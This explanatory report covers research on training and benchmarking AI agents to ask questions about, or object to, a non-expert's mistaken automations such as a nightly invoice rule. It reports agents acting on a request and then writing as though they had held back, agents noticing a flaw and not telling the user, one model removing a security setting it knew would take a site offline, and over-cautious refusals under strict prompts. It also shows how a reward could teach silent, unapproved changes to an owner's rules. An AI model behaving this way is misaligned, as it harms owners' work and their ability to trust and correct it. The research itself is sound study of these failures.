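The alert also has to get through. During a nine-hour outage in Wu's system, three separate alarms failed. One failed because a quiet-hours filter blocked both of its channels, including the one for emergencies. Wu concluded that an alert must not depend on whatever has failed. If the agent can't reach the e-mail service, it has to warn the owner by text message or in an app.

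A run that never starts can't send an alert. One of Wu's jobs never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, and it left no error to find. A separate program can detect this by checking for a report from each run and contacting the owner only when one is missing.

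## Training an agent to ask and to object

Whether an agent speaks up about a rule that looks wrong depends largely on its training. A separate program can detect a missing report, but it can't make the agent object. Common training methods often reward a model for agreeing with the user and finishing the task. Most research on this concerns factual questions, chat and programming, so its results apply only indirectly to automations set up by non-experts.

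### Why training favours agreement

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, and in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. For example, if a shop owner has just described the invoice rule, a rater in a hurry may well prefer the reply "Done, your rule is live" to a question about whether each customer should get the notice once or every night.

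Early research attributed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to preference training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that preference training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers that the model already tends to give.

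Later work has found that raters are only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred answers in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Averaged over the three models, their results were:

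| Behaviour | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when the user disputes it | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters the user or avoids challenging them when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the change came before preference training, which raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that the developers' choice of training examples may matter more than users' preferences.

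Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish deferring to a wrong claim in the question from giving up an answer when the user objects, two behaviours that other studies often combine. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, and either included a wrong claim, such as "I think the answer is B", or had the user object after the model answered. Models already deferred to claims after pre-training, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. At that stage they rarely gave up an answer just because the user objected, but every version with further training did so more often. When the objection named a different answer, most of these versions gave up answers they had been sure of about as often as answers they had doubted.

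These results seem to conflict with the 68% in the table, but the tests differed. Yang and colleagues' simulated users went on to offer arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a plain objection with no reason.

An agent that runs automations faces both situations. It starts by reading the configuration, which is a claim, and the user may then object to its doubt by saying "it's fine, it only sends one." If the findings from small models and factual questions carry over, better preference training might help the agent stand by its doubt after one objection, but would do less to make it doubt the configuration in the first place.

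### Why task rewards favour finishing

Agents also learn through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers mostly train leading search agents with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Saying that information is missing therefore always scores 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so training favours guessing.

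In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on maths problems with a reward for correct answers. They found that this could cut the rate at which a model declined unanswerable questions by more than 80%. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a necessary fact, and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to those.

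One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then declined 90% of unanswerable maths problems, compared with 2% after the ordinary training. It declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although it had trained only on maths. Its accuracy on solvable problems was unchanged on one test and fell by two to seven points on four others. The smallest model still declined almost none of the unanswerable maths problems, though its rate on the factual questions rose from 16% to 35%. Every problem came with an instruction to say "I don't know" if necessary, which an owner's automation won't include.

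The same bias can arise when developers train agents to run automations. If a training task counts as complete once the notices have gone out, an agent that sends all 200 gets full marks, while one that stops to ask may get none.

### What Anthropic does, and what its users see

Anthropic says it builds training scenarios that put Claude in ambiguous situations, then reinforces the choice to pause instead of assuming. It also uses Claude's constitution in training. The company points to data from Claude Code as a sign of the effect.

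Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how often Claude asked for clarification with how often users interrupted it, across 500,000 sessions. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, while interruptions rose much less. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a summary by the software company Cosmic. A turn is the work Claude does between two messages from the user. Interruptions also rose with users' experience, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, who approved fewer actions one by one and stepped in when something went wrong.

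Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for these stops. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

None of these categories covers telling the user that a clear request looks mistaken. Some objections may be counted under the first category, since an agent can object by suggesting another approach.

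The figures don't measure how much of this behaviour comes from training. Complex tasks contain more to ask about, so a model trained without the special scenarios would probably ask more questions on them too. Anthropic doesn't compare Claude with such a model. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the results.

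*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Baumann and colleagues were surprised by how rarely the agent asked compared with Anthropic's figures. The two studies covered different users and periods and classified stops differently, so neither study's rates are a safe estimate for other products.

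Most of these people were also doing software work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) inferred users' occupations in about 70% of some 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and software-related jobs were the largest group. It also rated how well each user understood the task. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A shop owner who knows late invoices well may be new to automation triggers, so it is hard to know which group's behaviour would better predict the shop owner's.

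### How CIGAsk teaches a model to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a training method called CIGAsk in enough detail to follow step by step. Its main test uses questions about financial tables. For example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model can think, ask a question (up to three times) or give its final answer.

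A second language model plays the user. It is given the year the user meant, but Li and colleagues instruct it not to reveal any figures or volunteer anything the model didn't ask about. If the model asks a vague question, such as "Can you provide more details?", the simulated user must ask what it needs to know instead of giving any information.

The model first learns to imitate about 1,300 example dialogues, then trains by reinforcement learning with a common method called GRPO. It makes five attempts at each question. Each attempt gets a score with three parts, and training makes the attempts that score above the average of the five more likely.

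The first part is the quality of the final answer, measured by how many words it shares with the correct one.

The second part rewards useful questions. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply:

IG = log *P*(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer | conversation without it).

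If the reply "2019" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, IG is log 3, or about 1.1. Li and colleagues limit IG to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3, so the reward for this question would be about 0.33. The reward resembles Deng and colleagues' information gain, but calculating it requires only the correct answer, not a written description of the user's goal. The copy that scores the questions has to be frozen because the scoring standard would otherwise shift as the model changed. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions, it ended up asking about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

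The third part, the asymmetric bonus, depends on whether the request was ambiguous according to a label in the training data:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Request is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Request is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Under the bonus, an agent that asks instead of staying silent gains 0.6 when the request is ambiguous and loses 0.3 when it is clear. Failing to ask a needed question therefore loses twice as much as asking a needless one.

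Li and colleagues compared the full method with simpler ones, using the same model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

| Method | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Instructed to ask every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Instructed to ask or answer as it sees fit | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
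| Imitation only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Instructing the model to ask when necessary didn't work here, since it asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. The model learned when to ask from the bonus, and the information gain made its questions more useful.

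If the trained model asks about 26% of clear requests, most of its questions will be needless, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. An agent that checks mostly sound automations would have the same problem. The same method, applied to a different starting model, Gemma-2-9B, produced a model that asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, or about 13 needed questions and 3 needless ones per 100 requests. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

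### Learning when to stop asking

A model can learn to ask good questions without learning how many to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to question people about a picture they wanted. The researchers started with a complete description of a photograph, hid 1 to 15 details, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description and answered only what the model asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the model's final description.

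Training raised the share of hidden details the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when it had to ask one question per detail. Training made no significant difference when the model couldn't ask questions, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

When the trained models could decide when to stop asking, they asked too few questions. They recovered 7 to 13 points less on average than when the number of questions was fixed, even though they could ask up to twice as many. This is probably because they had been trained only with a fixed number of questions, so nothing had rewarded a good decision to stop. Researchers can also deliberately train a model to ask less. Deng and colleagues gave a distracting question a lower reward than asking nothing, and their clarifier went from 4.2 questions per task to 1.3.

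M R and colleagues also tested the trained model with 76 people, who each tried to recreate several photographs and could stop answering questions at any time. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one helped them match the photographs more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. Training against a simulated user can therefore help with real ones. But these participants could answer almost any question by looking at the photograph, while a shop owner has no picture of the correct automation to check.

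In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) designed a reward that accounts for the decision to stop asking questions. In their task, a shopper asks about "that jacket" when several are in view, and the agent can ask up to three questions, for example about the brand or the price, before it picks a jacket. A correct choice adds 1 to the reward, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. If one question would be enough to identify the jacket, asking it and then choosing yields 0.9. Guessing with probability *p* of being right yields 2*p* − 1 on average, so the agent should ask unless it is more than 95% sure.

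Without training, the model did worse than one that never asked. It asked nothing in 74% of the ambiguous cases and asked something in 52% of the clear ones, often whether to add an item to the cart. Training it to imitate an ideal questioner that knew the right jacket raised its average reward to 0.938. Further reinforcement learning with two standard methods didn't improve on that. In one of five runs with GRPO, the model gradually stopped asking second questions, and its reward fell to 0.881. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same attempt count equally.

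The paper's method, BACE, avoided this by keeping the imitation-trained model fixed. That model writes one possible question and one possible answer, and reinforcement learning trains only a small component that chooses between them. Its average reward was 0.940, about the same as with imitation alone, and its five runs hardly differed.

Imitation was therefore the steadier method here, whereas Li and colleagues' imitation-trained model never asked anything. Khebour and Krishnaswamy gave the agent a list of the possible jackets, and it had no need to ask when the list had only one, but Li and colleagues' model had to notice the ambiguity itself. Checking an automation is closer to Li and colleagues' task, because no list shows what the owner might have meant.

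### Filling a gap is not the same as objecting

These methods teach a model to find out what is missing from a request. Nothing is obviously missing from the invoice rule, so this training might not help and could do harm. If someone added the rule to CIGAsk's training data, they would probably label it clear, since it states who gets which letter and when. The model would then receive a 0.3 penalty for asking about the nightly repeats.

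M R and colleagues' simulated user left things out but never asked for anything wrong. Shi and colleagues' training was a little closer to the invoice case, because some of their altered problems contained conditions that contradict each other or the real world. But they rewarded the model for saying "I don't know". An agent with the invoice rule can carry it out exactly as written, and instead has to explain why the result may be unwelcome.

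A developer can also tell an agent to be sceptical. Wu and colleagues, whose *XYEval* tests agents with users who give bad advice, wrote a prompt that tells the agent to look for the user's real goal and evaluate every suggestion critically. Another tells it not to give in to users who insist. Refusing to give in is sensible when a customer demands a refund they aren't owed, but a shop owner has the right to insist on nightly notices. An agent trained only on cases like the refund might learn to resist its owner when it should explain the problem once and then accept the decision.

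### A proposal for training data

Training an agent to object requires examples in which a complete instruction is wrong and similar examples in which it is right. The studies above provide most of the components for this training, but none has tested them all together.

1. **Start with a sound automation.** Its author writes down what it is for, such as "each customer gets one last warning before we call the debt collector".
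2. **Plant one known bug.** For example, the author replaces "on the day an invoice becomes 31 days overdue" with "while an invoice is more than 30 days overdue". Brackenbury and colleagues' ten classes of bug would provide a range of faults.
3. **Add an odd but intended partner.** This automation has the same suspicious feature, but its owner wants it. For instance, a rule might e-mail the shop's bookkeeper every night about each overdue invoice, because the bookkeeper works from the latest message.
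4. **Hide the goal in a simulated owner.** The simulated owner knows what should happen to the customers but doesn't know what a state trigger is. As in CIGAsk, it answers only what the agent asks. Some owners should also believe something false, such as "it only sends one", and correct themselves if the agent shows them the dated letters.
5. **Run a simulated week and score the result.** The agent earns a reward if the right people get the right messages, and pays for each question.

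In some pairs, a note or an old e-mail should reveal which rule is faulty, so the agent learns to look there first. In others, only the owner's goal should differ, so the agent has to ask about both rules and act on different answers.

The reward needs care. Suppose it follows Khebour and Krishnaswamy's: 1 if the week matches the hidden goal, −1 if it doesn't, and −0.1 for each question. With equal numbers of faulty and intended rules, and evidence that lets a careful agent tell them apart, the results would be:

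| What the agent does | Faulty rule | Intended rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs both as written | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks about both and follows the answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Asks only about the faulty rule | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Silently corrects the faulty rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent rewarded for the right result and penalized for asking questions would learn to change its owner's rules without permission, because silently correcting a rule gets the highest score. The score therefore has to count any unapproved change as a failure, even when the result is what the owner wanted.

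The table also shows that an agent that asks about everything averages only 0.05 less than one that asks about the right rule. Subtracting another 0.3 for a question that the available evidence had already answered, as CIGAsk does, would widen the gap to 0.2.

The proportion of faulty automations in training also matters. If a fraction *f* are faulty, running everything as written earns 1 − 2*f* on average, and asking about everything earns 0.9. An agent that never asks therefore scores higher than one that always asks when fewer than 5% are faulty. If the proportion is much larger, the agent may learn that most owners are wrong. Developers could include many ordinary automations, as Shi and colleagues did by altering only 10% of their problems, and then check how often the agent asks when faults are as common as in real use. They should also make the loss depend on the harm, so that the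 agent learns to give more weight to 160 needless letters than to a mislabelled newsletter.

The reward should favour specific objections over vague ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a model a reward of 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if it correctly names what is missing. Because the scenario's author knows which bug they planted, a second model could check whether the agent's message identifies it. "Are you sure about this rule?" would then score lower than "Each customer will get this notice again every night". The owner must also be able to answer the agent's questions. *Asking What Matters* rewarded questions about software tasks that were both relevant and answerable by typical users, and its 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5's performance with 41% fewer questions.

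Knowing the bug also lets the author write out what an ideal agent would do at each step, including what it would look up and say. A model could first learn to imitate these examples, as in the jacket task, and go on to reinforcement learning only if that improves the results.

### How this training could fail

The simulated owners are the weakest part of the training. When Li and colleagues used a smaller model to play the user, the share of ambiguous requests that the trained model asked about fell from 87% to 46%. Good questions led to little reward because the smaller model's replies were wrong. In a check of eight conversations, its reply matched the user's real intention only once. Asked which expense it meant, it named research and development when the right answer was selling and administrative costs.

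A more capable simulator can have the opposite problem of being too helpful. It may understand a question about state triggers that would baffle a shop owner, so the agent never learns to avoid jargon. Real owners also misremember what they agreed with customers, click "yes" to clear the screen, or don't reply for two days. M R and colleagues tried to imitate impatience by having simulated users stop answering at a random point, but this gave the model no clear advantage, even with other impatient simulated users. Developers could base the simulated owners on recorded conversations with lay people and test the trained agent on people whose answers it has never seen.

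Planted bugs may also be too easy to recognise. Shi and colleagues give the example of a clock problem changed to "25:15 o'clock", which a model could reject without much reasoning. They let the model that altered the problems choose a suitable change or refuse, but about 13% of the altered problems they checked were still not properly unanswerable. In an automation, a planted bug might leave behind an unusual phrase that the agent could learn to react to. Khebour and Krishnaswamy checked for such traces by having a simple program try to tell their artificial dialogues from real ones by their words and phrases alone. The program did only slightly better at this than at telling apart two random halves of the real dialogues. If a similar program could pick out the faulty automations, their author would have to rewrite them.

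The "sound" automations may contain unnoticed faults. Most of the openHAB rules that Nandi and Ernst studied had too few triggers, so real rules can't be assumed to be correct. If a faulty rule is labeled as sound, training will penalize the agent for asking a justified question. Someone would have to run each automation on realistic data and confirm the results with its owner before using it for training.

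An agent that has practised on ten classes of bug may recognise those and miss others. Developers can test for this by leaving one or two classes out of training and checking whether the agent still objects to them. They could also leave out a kind of work, for example by training on invoices and thermostats and testing on medicine reminders.

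## Testing whether an agent questions the right automations

A developer who has trained an agent to speak up still has to measure whether it questions the right automations. Most agent tests measure only how many tasks the agent completes. If the answer key for the invoice rule lists 40 notices to send tonight, an agent that sends them gets full marks whether or not it checked the rule. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, point out a similar problem with incomplete tasks: an agent that correctly guesses a missing detail gets the same score as one that asked for it. The difference would matter to the shop owner, because the agent's next guess may be wrong.

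The number of questions an agent asks doesn't show whether it questions the right automations. An agent that asked about every automation would catch every fault, but it would also exhaust its owner. Anthropic's figures on how often Claude asks for clarification don't show which questions were necessary either.

### How paired tests work

A paired test gives the agent two nearly identical tasks, one where it should act and one where it should hold back, and the agent passes only if it gets both right. For the invoice rule, the tasks could differ only in a note from the owner. If the note reads "keep sending this every night until they pay", the agent should run the rule. If it reads "one last letter, then the debt collector", the agent should point out to the owner that the rule will keep sending letters.

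An agent that always runs the rule fails the debt-collector task, and one that always objects fails the other task, so both score 0%. An agent that ignores the note and runs the rule at random with probability *q* gets both tasks right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%, so a higher score requires telling the two situations apart.

*AgentAbstain* applies this design to 263 pairs of tasks, such as booking travel, sending e-mail and managing files. An automated pipeline of language models wrote the tasks and 42 simulated workplaces with tools the agent can use. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the data or the tools, and that detail creates one of eight reasons to hold back. The table gives the share of pairs that models got completely right, averaged across 17 models.

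| Reason to hold back | Both tasks right |
|---|---|
| The available tools can't do the job | 67% |
| A necessary tool keeps failing | 56% |
| The agent discovers a danger, such as a "do not delete" tag | 55% |
| The request leaves out a necessary detail | 51% |
| The request could mean several different actions | 39% |
| The action is irreversible and has serious consequences | 36% |
| The request contradicts itself | 33% |
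| Two sources of information contradict each other | 28% |

Agents were better at noticing that they couldn't do something than that they shouldn't. The bottom row is the closest to a misspecified automation, such as one where the owner's note calls for one last letter but a dry run shows five.

### Acting well and holding back badly

Every model got less than 60% of the pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, a statistical tie. On average, the 17 models got 80.6% of tasks right when they should act, but only 59.1% when they should hold back. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini scored 65.4% for holding back and 90.5% for acting, so agents with similar paired scores can suit quite different automations.

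The agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that called for a change, such as sending an e-mail, and on 61.8% of those that only called for a report. So an owner can't assume that an agent will be more cautious with a payment than with a summary.

*AgentAbstain* scores both what the agent did and what it said. A program checks the tool-call record for the critical action, and a language model judges whether the agent declines, asks or flags the problem in its final message. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took no critical action but never explained why. A test of actions alone would have passed those runs, though an owner would have unsent notices and no explanation.

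In another 2.6% (115 runs), the agent acted and then wrote as though it had held back, so grading only the final message would miss the mistake. When a request to cancel a flight and book another contained contradictory instructions, seven models cancelled the flight first and mentioned the contradiction afterwards. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made this kind of mistake in roughly 10% of the tasks that called for a change.

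Some reasons to hold back, such as a failing tool or a warning in a file, become visible only once work has started. In 74% of the failures on tasks with such reasons, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool's output and carried on, so more checking would not have helped.

An instruction can make an agent hold back more often. The researchers added a strict policy telling the agent to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40.1% to 62.9% of pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 36.9% to 58.2%. But the researchers knew what the test contained when they wrote the policy. Gemini 3 Flash also held back needlessly about twice as often (11.5% of the time, up from 5.4%), and Opus 4.7, which had been well balanced, became too cautious.

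These results may not carry over to automations. Newer models have replaced the ones tested. Nobody answers the agent's questions, so the test doesn't measure whether it would use an answer well or accept being overruled. The tasks where the agent should act are ordinary, complete requests, whereas an agent checking automations has to recognise when a rule that looks wrong is correct.

### Users who give bad advice

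*XYEval*, by Wu and colleagues, is the closest test of a user who is sincerely mistaken. It adds bad advice to existing tasks from six benchmarks. For most of them, a language model that can see the correct solution writes one or two confident sentences pointing to the wrong file, cause or tool. For tau2-bench, where agents help simulated airline, shop and telecom customers, human experts wrote the false beliefs, such as one customer's conviction that upgrading to business class will solve everything.

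The table shows average scores on tau2-bench and Terminal-Bench, with and without the bad advice. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer.

| Model | tau2-bench | With bad advice | Terminal-Bench | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6 | 53.8 | 68.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 53.9 |
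| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 | 79.2 | 67.9 | 61.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 89.1 | 68.8 | 76.5 | 58.0 |

The largest relative drop was 46.7%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench. Comparing models on that benchmark may be unfair to the Gemini models, because each wrote its own bad advice, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the advice for Claude and GPT. A model may be especially good at writing advice that fools itself. On tau2-bench, every model faced suggestions from the same set of rules, and Claude Opus 4.8 still lost the least.

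A general warning about users who ask for the wrong thing cut the three Gemini models' performance drops on tau2-bench from between 26% and 37% to between 7% and 20%, but it made little difference on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs. When the warning named the exact piece of bad advice, the drops on tau2-bench shrank to between 0.6% and 6.5%. An agent running a non-expert owner's automation could get the general warning but not the exact one, because nobody has found the owner's mistake yet.

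In the ordinary version of tau2-bench, the simulated customer gives in as soon as the agent disagrees. Wu and colleagues also tested a customer who kept insisting until the agent explained why the idea wouldn't help. In one conversation, the customer asks, "Are you calling me a liar?" and the agent gives up and transfers the call, although it had the policy right. Insistence made less difference than the bad advice itself: it deepened the drop by less than five percentage points in each kind of customer service, and in one case the drop became slightly smaller.

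The agents' written reasoning shows that they sometimes notice a problem without mentioning it. On tau2-bench, the Gemini models recognised the flaw in the customer's idea in about 92% of conversations, but in 23% to 34% of those, depending on the model, the agent never told the customer. When the agent faced the insistent customer and was instructed to defend its reasoning, that share fell to between 7.5% and 10.1%. This is encouraging for automations, because it is much easier to tell an agent to report its doubts than to teach it to notice problems in the first place.

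Being able to check results also helped the agents. Agents ordered always to follow the bad advice on SWE-bench Verified still solved 50% to 61% of the tasks, because they ran the software's tests and corrected themselves. A dry run could similarly help an agent check an automation, provided any errors are visible in the results.

*XYEval* has a large gap as a measure of good judgement because the advice it adds is always bad. An agent could ignore every suggestion from its user without hurting its score. That agent would poorly serve the baker who has a private reason for using the more expensive supplier.

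### Knowing when to ask for help

HiL-Bench tests whether an agent asks for information it can't find or work out for itself. In its 300 programming and database tasks, trained annotators have removed or obscured 1,131 pieces of information, about four per task. In one task, the agent has to find the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor race but isn't told what counts as quick. An invoice rule that uses the phrase "badly overdue" poses much the same problem.

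Most of these gaps show up only as the agent works. The share of missing items that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about was 61% when it could look at the databases and 11% when it had only the database questions. An agent that reviews an automation's wording without seeing the owner's data would probably miss many gaps for the same reason.

The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. If a question is about one of the missing items, the colleague gives the exact answer, and otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Elfeki and colleagues combine the share of questions that were relevant (precision) with the share of missing items the agent asked about, using the same F1 formula as in Matsnev's study. This penalizes agents that ask many irrelevant questions. An agent that finds four of five missing items by asking 50 questions has a precision of only 8% and scores 14.5%.

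In the original experiment, four models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information. When they had to ask for it, they solved 4% to 24%. Newer models do far better, according to the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
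| GPT 6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 4.3 |

The leaderboard doesn't label these scores, but they are consistent with the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 on the leaderboard but scored 24% in the original experiment, so the conditions have probably changed, and comparing models within the table is safer than comparing them with the paper's results. Fable 5.2's score of 77.3 is still a large improvement over Opus 4.6, which suggests that the low scores from the other tests in this section are also out of date.

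The improvement is narrower than it looks. The test includes only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, so an agent with a score near 80 must be asking most of the necessary questions. The score doesn't measure how many unnecessary questions it also asks. Every task in the test also has something missing, and the colleague always answers correctly. An agent that runs automations will mostly see ones with nothing wrong, and their owner will sometimes give a wrong answer.

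### Agents that keep changing what is already right

An agent can also do damage by changing things that needed no change. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues studied this in *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) using refactoring, which means tidying a program's code without changing what it does. They took 60 programs that were already clean and had a simulated novice ask the agent to refactor each one ten times, without saying what to change or why. They tested two Claude models (Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini).

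Most of the improvement in quality came from the first round, so a sensible agent would have stopped after that. Only 454 of the 3,000 requests led to no edit. By the time the models first declined to edit or ran out of rounds, they had changed 8 to 31 times the original number of lines on the 50 short programs, and 0.5 to 0.9 times the original number on the larger programs.

An agent that declined to make changes sometimes resumed when asked again. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped soonest, in about the third round, but when the novice kept asking, it started again and changed nearly seven times the original number of lines. On the larger programs, 72% of its messages that seemed to indicate no change was needed came with an edit. Jiang and colleagues found those messages by searching for key phrases, so some of the apparent contradictions may come from misread sentences.

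A standing automation repeats its request because of a schedule, so the repetition doesn't suggest dissatisfaction as it might if a person asked ten times. If an owner sets up "tidy the customer list every night", the agent will receive the same vague request on the hundredth night, when the list has long been tidy. A good agent would then report that there was nothing to do, but one like those in this study might keep merging and renaming customers.

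Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *YOU'RE RIGHT, LET ME FIX IT*, tested how an agent responds when someone wrongly blames its work for a fault. Their test, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks. In each, the work is correct before the accusation, and the files contain evidence supporting the work. The agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for more information.

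Suppose the invoice rule correctly sends one notice per invoice. One notice lands in a customer's spam folder, the customer says it never arrived, and the owner tells the agent that the rule is broken. If the agent then changes the rule to send the notice every night, it breaks an automation that was working.

Mao and colleagues ran 14 models in Claude Code and measured the damage by replaying what would happen next. In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. The test then attempts 60 secure connections, which all fail if the agent has removed the certificate's setting. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that removing the setting would take the secure site offline, but removed it anyway. The share of runs in which a model damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, with Claude Opus 5 at 19.7% and GPT-5.6-Sol at 48.2%.

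The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. The stronger models did damage less often, but when they did, they had often cited the evidence that the work was right. The damage rate also depended on the software running the model. Grok 4.5 did damage in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another program for running agents. Testing the model alone would therefore be a poor way to predict how a product built on it will behave.

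A simple rule required the agent to have new evidence, which it could check for itself, before reversing or deleting verified work. Across two models in four programs, this cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. Blocking the next irreversible action whenever the agent's recent messages looked like a false confession cut it to 10.8%. But every accusation in the test is false, so the experiment can't measure how often these safeguards would stop an agent from fixing a real fault.

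An agent that is quick to doubt its owner's configuration could do well at catching faulty rules and badly at defending sound ones. Apart from *AgentAbstain*, each of these tests has a blanket policy that would do well on at least its main score:

| Test | Blanket policy that would do well |
|---|---|
| *AgentAbstain* | None |
| *XYEval*, by Wu and colleagues | Ignore every suggestion from the user |
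| HiL-Bench leaderboard, by Scale Labs | Ask about everything |
| Repeated refactoring, by Jiang and colleagues | Refuse every request after the first |
| CAVE-Bench, by Mao and colleagues | Never change finished work |

### Scoring an agent on lay automations

Suppose a developer tests two agents on pairs of automations that non-experts built. In each pair, one automation is faulty and the other looks odd but does what its owner wants. An agent gets a pair right if it questions only the faulty one. Agent A questions 90% of the faulty automations and 60% of the odd but intended ones. Agent B questions 70% of the faulty automations and 10% of the odd but intended ones. If the results within a pair are independent, A gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs right and B gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%.

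Half of the automations in a paired test are faulty, but the proportion in real use is probably much lower. Suppose 100 of 1,000 automations are faulty, and the agents question the other 900 at the same rate as the odd but intended ones in the test.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Useful questions | 90 | 70 |
| Needless questions | 540 | 90 |
| Faults missed | 10 | 30 |
| Share of questions that are useful | 14% | 44% |

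In the paired test, 60% of agent A's questions were useful, compared with only 14% in actual use, although the agent hasn't changed. This is a base-rate effect. When faults are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real finds.

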